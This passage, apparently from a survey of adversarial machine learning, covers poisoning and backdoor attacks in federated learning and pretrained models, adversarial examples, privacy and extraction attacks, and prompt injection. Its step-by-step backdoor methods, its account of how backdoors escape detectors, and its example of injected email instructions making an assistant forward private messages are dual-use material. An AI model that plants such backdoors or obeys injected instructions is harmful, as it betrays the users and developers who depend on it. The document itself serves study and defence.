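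Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, built attacks on this principle. In each round, the attacker estimates which way each parameter would move without the attack and pushes it the other way. Against the median and trimmed mean, an attacker who sees only the compromised devices' models uses them to estimate the spread of honest values, then submits values three to four standard deviations from the mean. Against Krum, the attacker makes the compromised models nearly identical so that each has close neighbours, which makes Krum likely to pick one of them.

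The table compares these attacks with flipping the labels of all the data on the compromised devices. The attacker controlled 20 of 100 devices, and the figures are the final neural network's error rates in per cent.

| Data and rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Chosen updates, seeing only compromised devices | Chosen updates, seeing all devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
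| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| MNIST, median | 6 | 16 | 28 | 32 |
| Tissue images, Krum | 29 | 43 | 73 | 81 |
| Tissue images, trimmed mean | 17 | 37 | 69 | 69 |
| Tissue images, median | 17 | 17 | 57 | 63 |

Attackers clearly did more damage by controlling the updates than by controlling the data. Flipping every label is a crude attack, though, so the true difference is probably smaller than the table shows. The difference was small in one case, a breast cancer dataset with Krum, where flipped labels raised the error from 3% to 14% and chosen updates raised it to 17%.

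Krum did worst on the image data, probably because it keeps only one model, so an attacker whose model is picked replaces the entire global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that Krum made their backdoor attack stronger. Krum also lowers accuracy when nobody attacks. In a test by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where 1,000 participants held dissimilar data, accuracy was 46.9% with Krum, compared with 86.6% for each of plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean.

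Fang and colleagues also tried removing local models that increased the error or the loss on a set of validation examples. Removing those that increased the loss worked against the attack on the trimmed mean but not against the one on Krum. A more recent defence, *FedSurrogate* (2026), keeps suspicious participants in the round but replaces the layers of their models that matter most for a backdoor with the corresponding layers from the most similar trusted participant. This preserves what the suspicious participant's other layers have learned, which would help if the suspicion is wrong.

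Most of these defences require the server to inspect individual updates, which can reveal private data. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In the example, the server would receive only the total of the 100 submissions, 900, which is the same total that 100 honest participants with a boundary of 9 would produce.

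A server that can inspect every model update can still be hard to protect. In an attack described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker adds a term to the local training loss that penalises whatever the server's detector measures. If the detector measures only the size of an update, the attacker can scale the update up to the permitted limit.

### How many participants an attacker can control

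Shejwalkar and colleagues object that nobody could control 20% of the participants in a large system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them, a share often assumed in research, would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a practical upper limit for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for those who also control the updates. For Gboard, these limits would still mean 1 million and 100,000 phones.

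With these shares and plain averaging, they measured the following accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | Chosen updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust. That seems too strong, since averaging lost ten percentage points on FEMNIST when one participant in 10,000 was malicious. The table also shows that attackers who could choose their updates did more damage than those who could not, even with a tenth as many participants.

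The case for simple defences is stronger. With robust rules, attackers who controlled 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings, and norm bounding protected the model as well as far more complicated methods. In systems with up to about a hundred participants, such as groups of banks or hospitals, poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues also think attackers are unlikely to be able to choose updates in these systems, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. Their experiments couldn't test this judgement about institutions.

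They studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy. Their results don't contradict the backdoor experiments, in which eight participants out of 80,000 were enough, or the results of Fang and colleagues, whose attacks became effective only above 10% to 15% of devices. The dispute is mostly about whether an attacker could control that many devices. Fang and colleagues point out that an attacker may register fake devices instead of breaking into real ones. How easy that is must depend on how the server admits participants.

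Later writers have taken both sides on whether these attacks are realistic. Vassilev and colleagues agree that attacks on overall accuracy usually require a large percentage of participants. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that an attacker may not need to control the updates, because poisoned data can sometimes have the same effect. False data are easy to supply on platforms that learn from users' activity, and Facebook alone reported removing about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

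### When poisoned data can do the same damage

Anything an attacker can do with false data, they can also do by writing updates, since they can train on the false data and submit the result. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove the converse under certain conditions. In their setting, each participant $i$ keeps a personal model $\theta_i$ fitted to local data $D_i$, and the server keeps a shared model $\rho$. In the simplest version, training minimises

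$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i, D_i) + \lambda \sum_i \lVert \rho - \theta_i \rVert^2$$

The first sum makes each personal model fit its owner's data. The second keeps the personal models and the shared one close to each other. In each round, honest participants send the server the gradient of their own term in the second sum, but an attacker who controls the updates can send any vector.

The theorem states that if such an attacker can steer the shared model to some target, then a dataset exists that brings it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof constructs the dataset:

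1. Let the attacker's vectors settle down to a limit $g$ while the shared model settles at $\rho$. An honest participant whose personal model was $\theta = \rho - g/(2\lambda)$ would send exactly $g$, so the attacker could have used this personal model instead of false vectors.
2. The attacker generates random inputs and labels them with that model. Given enough of them, training on the labelled inputs leads back to nearly the same personal model.

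The proof assumes that the learning rate is constant, that the attacker's vectors converge, and that the loss is convex, which prevents training from getting stuck in different minima. The second step also assumes that a participant who supplies enough data always ends up with the model that labelled that data. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition, but the one-feature classifier doesn't, because no data between 0 and 10 can produce a boundary of 405.

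Deep networks don't generally meet this condition either, because many different parameter settings compute the same function, so data can't single one out. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the result only to fine-tuning a network's last layer, and only if the attacker can create inputs with any features they choose. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, calls the two kinds of attack equivalent without mentioning these conditions, which makes the theorem sound much broader than it is. The theorem also compares where training finally settles, so it doesn't apply to a one-round attack whose effect later fades.

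Where the conditions hold, the attack can require little data. Farhadkhani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest participants, who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on, and effectively achieved this with only 2,000 points. The points were random images close to the boundaries between classes, where a label is most informative. A person would presumably see that they weren't digits.

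In linear regression a single point is enough, but it has to be conspicuous because the size of its input grows with the number of participants and the size of its label grows with the square of that number. If the points are of ordinary size, the number needed also grows with the square of the number of participants.

These conditions also suggest defences. A participant needs enough data to determine their personal model, so capping each participant's data should weaken the attack, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found such a cap highly effective against poisoned data. Farhadkhani and colleagues changed the penalty from the squared distance to the distance itself, so that each participant's pull on the shared model is at most $\lambda$, however far away their personal model is. This stopped the attack on MNIST when the attacker chose the updates, for much the same reason that a limit of 1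 keeps the boundary at 5.01.

No rule can remove the attacker's influence completely when honest participants disagree. Suppose that 80 participants favour a boundary of 4 and 20 favour 6, and the server knows that at most 20 are attackers. If the attackers are the 20 who favour 6, the right answer is 4. If they are 20 of the 80 who favour 4, the remaining 80 participants are honest and their average is 4.5. The submissions are identical in both cases, so a server that answers 4 is right in the first case and wrong by 0.5 in the second. Other researchers had proved this kind of limit for attackers who submit models directly, and the equivalence extends it to those who submit only data.

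For neural networks, an attacker who controls only the data can still only approximate a desired update. The gradient-cancelling attack of Lu, Kamath and Yu and the label-flipping attack of Jha and colleagues both start from the parameters the attacker wants the developer to end up with, and search for data that lead training towards them. These attacks bring control of the data closer to control of the parameters, but they require far more computation than setting the parameters directly.

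### Downloaded weights

Someone who publishes a pretrained model controls all its parameters, and no honest participants dilute their contribution. They don't have to be the model's original developer. In an attack called TrojNN, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker takes a trained network, works out a suitable trigger from it, and retrains it on outside data that contain the trigger. The attacker could then publish the altered copy as an improved version. (A download may also contain malicious code, which is logic corruption.)

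The customer usually fine-tunes the model before using it. Any retraining of the one-feature classifier would remove the attack, because training computes the boundary afresh from the customer's data. But fine-tuning a neural network starts from the supplied parameters and often changes only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers still turn the trigger into features the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have designed "latent" backdoors to survive this kind of fine-tuning on clean data.

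A backdoor is less likely to survive when the customer retrains more of the network. Fine-tuning removed or weakened two of the three traffic sign backdoors that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested. But a customer can't rely on fine-tuning, because clean fine-tuning data rarely contain the trigger and so may do little to change the network's response to it.

### Looking for backdoors in finished models

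Customers who download a model seldom see how its publisher trained it, so TrojAI, an IARPA programme, concentrated on testing the finished model. In 2022 it added work on removing backdoors. NIST ran a public leaderboard for detectors. The final report by Reese and colleagues describes useful tools and several failures.

Detectors that analyse a model's parameters don't need to run it on any inputs. They worked best when testers had a reference set of other models. They worked less well on large models because a backdoor's statistical traces became too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

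Other detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. For image classifiers, they typically search for a pattern that makes the model give the same answer whatever the image shows. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such methods generally assume a fixed pattern. These methods would have trouble with the green-car trigger of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which has no patch to reconstruct. For text, the number of candidates also makes the search harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. An attacker can also use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as the trigger. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

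A third approach trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones. It applies to images, text and other data, but according to Vassilev and colleagues it requires training thousands of example models first, which would be impractical for large models. In the TrojAI programme, detectors that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

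An alarm from a backdoor detector is hard to interpret because models also learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data. If a model treats grass as evidence of a cow, an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features without further assumptions about the attack. A developer would want to fix either fault, but an alarm isn't proof that the supplier is dishonest.

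A model may still be unsafe to use after defenders find a backdoor, because they can't be certain of removing it completely. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend checking where a model came from, filtering its inputs and monitoring its behaviour in use, since no single safeguard is sufficient.

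## What an attacker can do at test time

Anyone who can use a model can try to attack it, even without access to its data, code or parameters. But at test time training is over and $\theta$ is fixed, so the attacker can only choose inputs and learn from outputs. In the classifier with one feature, the boundary stays at 5 whatever the attacker does. To make the model label an item at 6 as A, the attacker has to move the item by more than 1, and the attack fails if the item can't change that much.

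Models with thousands of features are easier to fool because many small changes can add up. How an attacker finds the right changes depends on what they can see of the model.

### Levels of access

Chakraborty and colleagues define these levels using the training formula. Their white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, much as in Biggio and Roli's definition, but they divide black-box attackers into three kinds:

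- An **adaptive** attacker can send the model any input, see the answer, and use it to choose the next input.
- A **strict** black-box attacker can collect pairs of inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs.
- A **non-adaptive** attacker doesn't query the model but has data from the same distribution as its training data.

If the target is a spam filter, the adaptive attacker might have an account with the mail provider and send test messages to it. The strict attacker can only see which of other people's messages the filter blocks. The non-adaptive attacker has a collection of similar mail but has never seen which messages the filter blocks.

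| Attacker | What they have | How they find an input that fools the model |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model, its parameters and the training procedure | Compute the gradient |
| Adaptive black-box | Answers to inputs of their choice | Estimate the gradient from the answers, or train a substitute on them |
| Strict black-box | Inputs and answers they didn't choose | Train a substitute on the pairs |
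| Non-adaptive black-box | Data like the training data | Train a substitute on the data |

Chakraborty and colleagues don't apply these definitions consistently. They call a well-known method of copying models strict black-box, although the attacker chooses the inputs. They also write that a black-box attacker's main objective is to train a local model, but many attackers with query access never train one.

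Vassilev and colleagues use "adaptive" differently, to describe an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. They also separate testing data control from query access, although the two often occur together. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign controls an input to every passing car but doesn't see the models' outputs, while a customer of a cloud service can query its model but can't influence other customers' inputs.

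### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker can calculate how the loss would change if any feature of the input changed slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and others introduced, uses this to build an adversarial example in one step:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any feature. The attacker raises a feature by $\epsilon$ if that increases the loss, and otherwise lowers it by $\epsilon$.

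Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "dog" if the total is positive. For this image the total is 0.5. The attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, which is hard to see. By lowering the numbers with positive weights and raising the others, the attacker reduces the total by

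$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96$$

so it falls to −0.46 and the model no longer sees a dog. If the attacker raised and lowered the numbers at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically move by less than 0.02. Knowing the gradient makes the same amount of change about 55 times as effective.

Papernot and colleagues conclude that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave too much like linear models on inputs far from their training data. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that models rely on features that predict the label well but mean nothing to people.

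Because a single step is only approximate, projected gradient descent takes many small steps and brings the input back within the limit after each one. Attacks in domains such as network traffic need further restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images tend to produce examples that couldn't exist in those domains.

Researchers had fooled spam filters with altered inputs by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradients to alter inputs and fool neural networks and other models. According to Papernot and colleagues, an early network for MNIST digits misclassified 89.4% of the examples made with the fast gradient sign method. Training on such examples with their correct labels reduced this to 17.9%. Another early method changed an average of 4% of an image's features and made a network classify the image as the attacker's chosen digit 97% of the time.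 These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the networks were small and later attacks are stronger.

### Queries and substitute models

An attacker who can't compute the gradient can estimate it if the model returns its confidence, by slightly changing one feature at a time and seeing how the confidence changes. For the image above, a single estimate would take 3,073 queries, one for the original and one for each number in the image. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent, more efficient methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total. If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move gradually towards the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

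Alternatively, an attacker can train a substitute model, use its gradients to craft adversarial examples, and send them to the real model. This works because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning an input that fools one model is likely to fool another, even one trained on different data. Papernot and colleagues describe two early tests in which attackers trained substitutes on a remote model's answers. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples, and a simpler model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96%. Relying on transfer makes it harder for the attacker to choose which wrong answer the model gives.

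Attacking through a substitute model also defeats some defences. A developer can train a model so that its output hardly changes near the training examples, which leaves a white-box attacker with gradients close to zero. But the substitute's gradients are still useful, and inputs crafted with them often fool the protected model too.

An attacker who reads the training data only to build a substitute model leaves the developer's model unchanged. The attack on that model's predictions takes place at test time, so read access fits better here than under training. Papernot and colleagues list it under training because they count attempts to "learn, influence or corrupt" the model as attacks on training. Chakraborty and colleagues in effect count this attacker twice, as the weakest attacker in training and as the non-adaptive attacker at test time. Reading private data does harm in itself, but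 Papernot and colleagues treat that as an ordinary access control problem.

Outside research, attackers often use cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some by people wearing masks or showing pictures of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples made with simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images. This sample excludes any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, so it doesn't rule out the use of gradients.

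### How well image classifiers resist

Researchers compare defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. RobustBench is a public leaderboard of these results. It uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attack methods that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as widely accepted. For CIFAR-10, the main limit is 8/255 for each pixel value, as in the calculation above.

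In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy, meaning accuracy under attack, of 73.71%. The attack fooled it on about one in five of the images it would otherwise have got right, even though its developers had added 300 million synthetic images to the usual training set. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top model's accuracy was 75.22% without the attack and 42.67% with it.

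*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed a 2024 model in first place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in June 2026. *VanillaBench* uses 98 robust models from the same leaderboard, none published after 2024. Progress on this benchmark seems to have slowed, although researchers may have turned to other problems.

The second-place model shows why a standard attack isn't enough to measure robustness. It adds a component to the leading model. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the new component, slightly below the leading model's. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of similar results, including one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences.

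Researchers consider three defenses resilient so far. One is adversarial training, which companies could also use to get around the protective noise in people's photos. Another is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, the developer has a guarantee that no sufficiently small change to that input can alter it. Like adversarial training, smoothing usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. The third is formal verification, which mathematically proves claims about the model's output but takes too much computation for most large models. None of these guarantees or scores covers an attacker who exceeds the assumed limit on changes to the input, for instance by covering part of a sign with a large sticker.

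### What the answers reveal

Query access can also reveal information the owner meant to keep private. In the one-feature classifier, each answer can halve the range in which the boundary might lie, so 14 queries locate it to within 0.001. An attacker who knew 199 of the 200 training examples could then work out the last one to within 0.2, because the boundary is the average of all 200 values. Vassilev and colleagues describe a reconstruction attack on neural networks that also assumes the attacker knows every training example but one.

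Membership inference needs less prior knowledge. Training makes the loss small on the training examples, so an unusually small loss on a patient's record suggests that the record was among them. The simplest attack compares the loss with a fixed threshold. Another attack, which takes more computation, trains many "shadow" models, with and without particular records, to learn how a record's presence in the training data changes a model's outputs. Vassilev and colleagues report that the two methods are about equally precise when the attacker can accept only a few false alarms.

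False alarms matter because most people aren't in any given training set. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 patients from a region of 100,000 people. A test that flags half of those patients and 5% of everyone else would flag 500 patients and 4,950 other people, so only 9% of its alarms would be right. If it flagged 5% of the patients and 0.1% of everyone else, a third of its alarms would be right.

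Language models can also reproduce parts of their training text word for word. An attacker collects many continuations from a model and uses membership inference to separate memorised text from invented text. The attack works better if the attacker already knows part of the text, and larger models are more susceptible. Vassilev and colleagues report that some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes named the wrong owner. They also cite theoretical work showing that some memorisation is necessary for nearly optimal accuracy, so better training may not remove the problem. Villa and colleagues argue that hiding the training data from users conflicts with making a model useful. They recommend removing private data from the corpus or restricting access to models fine-tuned on private data.

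Copying a simple model can take very few queries. Suppose the one-feature classifier returned a probability $p$ for class B, with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = wx + b$$

If the model returns 0.269 at $x = 4$ and 0.881 at $x = 7$, the attacker can solve two equations to find $w = 1$ and $b = -5$. The attacker then has the whole model, including its boundary at 5. With $d$ features, this takes $d + 1$ suitable queries. Papernot and colleagues point out that solving equations doesn't work if the model returns only labels.

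Larger models are much harder to copy. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that exact extraction is impossible and that even finding a functionally equivalent copy is computationally infeasible in general. Attackers can still make useful approximations or recover parts of a model. In one case, by querying commercial language models, researchers found the size of the models' internal representations and recovered one layer, up to symmetries that don't affect the output. Any such progress moves a black-box attacker closer to white-box access.

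Differential privacy protects against membership inference and reconstruction. In its original form, it requires that for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results of the training procedure $M$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, including someone's record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Developers often use much larger values to preserve accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, which used $\varepsilon = 19.61$. This allows a factor of about 330 million, so the guarantee alone offers very little protection. Actual leakage may be far smaller, and they recommend measuring it by planting artificial records in the training set and attacking the model.

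Differential privacy doesn't prevent model copying, and it may not hide facts about the whole training set, such as the share of patients with a certain disease. Providers can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both.

### Prompts as inputs

A language model's input is its prompt, so an attack through the prompt is a test-time attack. In many applications, the prompt combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside material such as an email or a web page. Nothing reliably separates instructions from data in the prompt, so the model can follow instructions in text that the developer regards as data.

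In a direct attack, the user writes the malicious text, for example to make the model produce something its developer forbids. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions into material that the model will read on a user's behalf. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for the ability to change such material, including documents that an application retrieves. The victim is often the user. If an assistant has access to someone's mailbox, an email from a stranger could cause it to forward private messages.

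Attacks on images usually have to stay close to an original, but a malicious prompt can be any text that fits in the model's context window. Most prompts also have no agreed correct answer. This makes it hard to define an equivalent of an image classifier's robust accuracy, and a low attack success rate in a test may only mean that the testers ran out of time or ideas. The same levels of access apply to language models as to image classifiers. An attacker can use gradients to craft prompts against a model with public parameters, and those prompts sometimes also work on models that offer only query access.

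In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that leading models remained highly vulnerable to direct attacks and that no available defence gave full protection against indirect ones. Developers train models to prioritise developer instructions over outside text, and use other models to screen inputs and outputs. Because these measures can fail, Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to assume, when designing applications, that a model exposed to malicious text may produce malicious output.

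Villa and colleagues (who wrote a year later) likewise find that training makes models safer but isn't a universal defence. They review several systems that treat the model as untrustworthy and limit what it can do:

- FIDES labels each piece of data by its confidentiality and trustworthiness and blocks actions that would break fixed rules about these labels. People have to assign the rules by hand, and it isn't clear how often the system stops before finishing a task.
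- Progent restricts which tools an agent, a model that can take actions, may use. It doesn't address harmful text in the agent's answers.
- Conseca and ControlValve use a language model to write rules for each task, so their protection depends on how well that model does.

Fixed rules seem more dependable where developers can write them, because a malicious prompt can't change them. However, they may make the agent refuse to do things its user wants.

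### What remains after an attack

Villa and colleagues classify attacks through prompts as transient and attacks through training data as persistent. In the one-feature classifier, an attacker who moves an item from 6 to 4.9 changes the answer for that item, but the model still labels the next item at 6 as B. An attacker who adds 34 points at 10 to class A during training changes the answer for every item at 6 until the developer removes the points and retrains.

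The harm from a test-time attack may last much longer than its "transient" effect on the model. Nobody can take back a private message that an assistant has forwarded or a model that an attacker has copied. An attacker can also reuse an adversarial example until the model changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe single patterns that cause errors when added to most images, even for networks with different architectures. One attack may also affect many people, since a sticker on a road sign may fool many cars and a malicious web page may reach many users' assistants.

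A developer can respond to a known test-time attack without retraining, by blocking an account or filtering an input. The weakness remains in the model, and an attacker may be able to exploit it with other inputs. Undoing a training attack usually requires finding the cause and retraining the model.

Poisoning and test-time attacks also leave different evidence. Poisoned examples can be examined later if the developer keeps the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues describe forensic methods that trace an error back to the examples responsible. A test-time attack leaves the data and parameters unchanged, so investigators have to rely on records of the model's use. Hundreds of nearly identical queries from one account should stand out in a provider's logs. But an attacker who prepares an input on a substitute model trained on similar data may send the real model only one query, which looks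 like any other.

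## Attacks that span both phases, and systems that keep learning

A backdoor has no effect until the model receives an input containing its trigger, so most backdoor attacks require access both during training, to plant the trigger, and at test time, to present it. Other attackers inject a few examples during training to make their later queries or altered inputs more effective. Some systems keep learning while in use, so the same message can be a test input and later a training example.

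### Planting a trigger and presenting it

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described what Vassilev and colleagues call the first backdoor poisoning attack. In its main scenario, a user hires an outside firm to train a neural network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on held-out examples. A dishonest firm can change anything about the training, or even set parameters by hand, but it can't change the network's design, which the user chooses.

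Without that restriction, the firm could add a second network that looks for the trigger and overrides the first when it finds one. With it, a single set of parameters has to do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found such parameters by training on doctored data. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the attack works like this:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, in the simplest case one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit can set off the backdoor.
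2. The attacker copies some randomly chosen training images, adds the pixel to the copies and gives the copies a wrong label. The originals stay in the training set.
3. The attacker trains the network on originals and copies together.
4. The user tests the network on clean digits and sees nothing unusual.
5. At test time, the attacker adds the pixel to a digit, and the network gives the planted answer.

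Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normally trained network's. On digits with the trigger pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time. Another version made the network read every digit as the next one, and that network had a slightly lower error rate on clean digits than the normally trained one (0.48% compared with 0.50%). Some filters in its first layer seemed to respond only to the trigger. The attack worked when doctored copies made up 10% of the training set, a much larger share than in the 250-document study.

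The same method worked on a detector for US traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs (%) | Stop signs with the trigger classified as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

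A user who looked only at the average would probably accept all three backdoored networks. The separate figures for speed-limit signs are more suspicious, particularly the 12-point drop for the bomb.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This suggests that the test-time half of the attack may require very little, in this case a sticky note and access to a public road, though one photo can't show how well the trigger works in rain or from a distance.

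The backdoor partly survived when a second user retrained the network's last three layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. Gu and colleagues then strengthened the backdoor by finding the neurons that respond to the trigger and multiplying the weights leading into them by 20. This cut accuracy to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on clean signs, a drop that a careful user might notice.

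Copying images and adding them to the training set is data injection. Multiplying weights is model control. In some of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues also changed the training algorithm's settings to make training converge, which is logic corruption. *BadNets* is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker who can only submit images could do. The 2017 experiments by Chen and others are better evidence, because the attacker only added a few dozen images.

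A backdoor attack requires action at both training and test time, so a defender can stop it at either phase. A firm that trains a model to read X-rays can plant a backdoor, but it can't use the backdoor without a way to get the trigger into a hospital's images.

### Injecting data to help a later attack

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only published attacks that require an attacker to control both training data and test inputs. Some backdoors, however, don't require control of test inputs. The film-review backdoor that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted activates whenever somebody mentions a certain director, so its attacker needs no access at test time.

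A possible counterexample comes from privacy research. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who injects data once and then only queries the finished model. The attacker wants to learn about other people's training data, for instance whether it includes a certain record.

Adding many copies of that record would be a mistake, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the original was there. The attacker instead wants the original's presence to make as much difference as possible. This is easiest to see with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training examples and gives a new input the most common label among, say, the five closest. Suppose the attacker has a patient's record, which would carry the label "ill", and adds five examples:

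- two copies of the record labelled "ill"
- two copies labelled "healthy"
- one slightly altered version labelled "healthy"

The attacker then asks the classifier about the record. If the original is in the training set, the five closest examples are the original and the four exact copies, so "ill" wins by three votes to two. If it isn't, the altered version is the fifth closest example and "healthy" wins by three to two. As long as no other record is that close, a single query always reveals whether the original is in the training set.

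One example rarely has such a clear effect on a neural network, but poisoning still helps the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues added eight images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 to find out whether one particular image was among the original 50,000. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this raised the share of training images the attacker identified from 7% to 59%. In another test, a language model's training text contained a secret six-digit number. The attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it without poisoning, and 230 after adding 64 sentences to the text.

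The effect was largest for examples that had been hardest to detect before. Tramèr and colleagues didn't require the added examples to look normal, so a filter might catch some of them. Differential privacy should still work, because its guarantee covers every possible training set, including a poisoned one. Cryptographic methods let several companies train a model together without showing each other their data, but they offer less protection than they appear to, because a company can follow the protocol exactly and still contribute poisoned data.

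This attack uses capabilities from both phases. It is consistent with Vassilev and colleagues' statement, but only because the attacker needs no more than query access at test time, which their taxonomy lists separately from testing data control. Their statement doesn't mean that only backdoors combine the two phases.

Poisoning can also make evasion easier. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier with one feature to label an item at 6 as A:

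| Points added at 10, labelled A | Boundary | Distance from the item at 6 to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 5.36 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 5.67 | 0.33 |
| 34 | 6.01 | None |

After ten injected points, the attacker has to move the item by only a little over 0.64 instead of 1. Either capability could also be enough alone, with 34 injected points or a large enough change to the item. But if the developer's filter lets through only ten points and the item can't change by more than 0.7, the attack works only if the attacker combines them. A developer who tests for poisoning and evasion separately would wrongly conclude that the item is safe.

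### When test inputs become training data

Attackers have sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to poison its spam filter. Others submitted variants of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, to make it misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in these cases, as with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the attackers acted after the system's release and relied on it to keep learning. The operator of such a system repeatedly runs the training formula with recent inputs added to $X$, which lets every user inject some data.

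How much power depends partly on what the system forgets. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. It keeps the average $c$ of past data points and accepts a new point $x$ if it lies within a distance $r$ of that average. After each accepted point, it updates the average:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x - c)$$

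If the detector remembers everything, $n$ is the number of points so far and keeps growing. If it remembers only a fixed number of points, $n$ stays the same. (The formula then describes the simplest case, in which the detector makes room by discarding a point equal to the current average.)

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point well outside the normal range. The best strategy is to send points just inside the edge of the range, on the side nearest the target. The detector accepts each one and moves its average slightly towards the target, which moves the edge as well.

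Suppose the average is 20, $r$ is 1 and the detector has processed 100 points. To get a value of 24 accepted, the attacker must move the average to 23. If the detector has a fixed memory of 100 points, each attack point moves the average by 0.01, so 300 points are enough. If it keeps every point, each attack point moves the average less than the one before, and the attacker needs about 1,900. Moving the average by 10 would take 1,000 points in the first detector and about 2.2 million in the second. In general, the number of attack points needed grows in proportion to the distance the average must move when memory is limited, and exponentially when it isn't. But a detector that keeps every point adapts very slowly when normal traffic changes.

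Kloft and Laskov describe an attacker who can append data but cannot overwrite it. This is data injection if the detector has unlimited memory. When memory is limited, each attack point replaces a clean one that the detector would otherwise have kept. By the sorting test this is data modification, even though the detector deletes the clean point.

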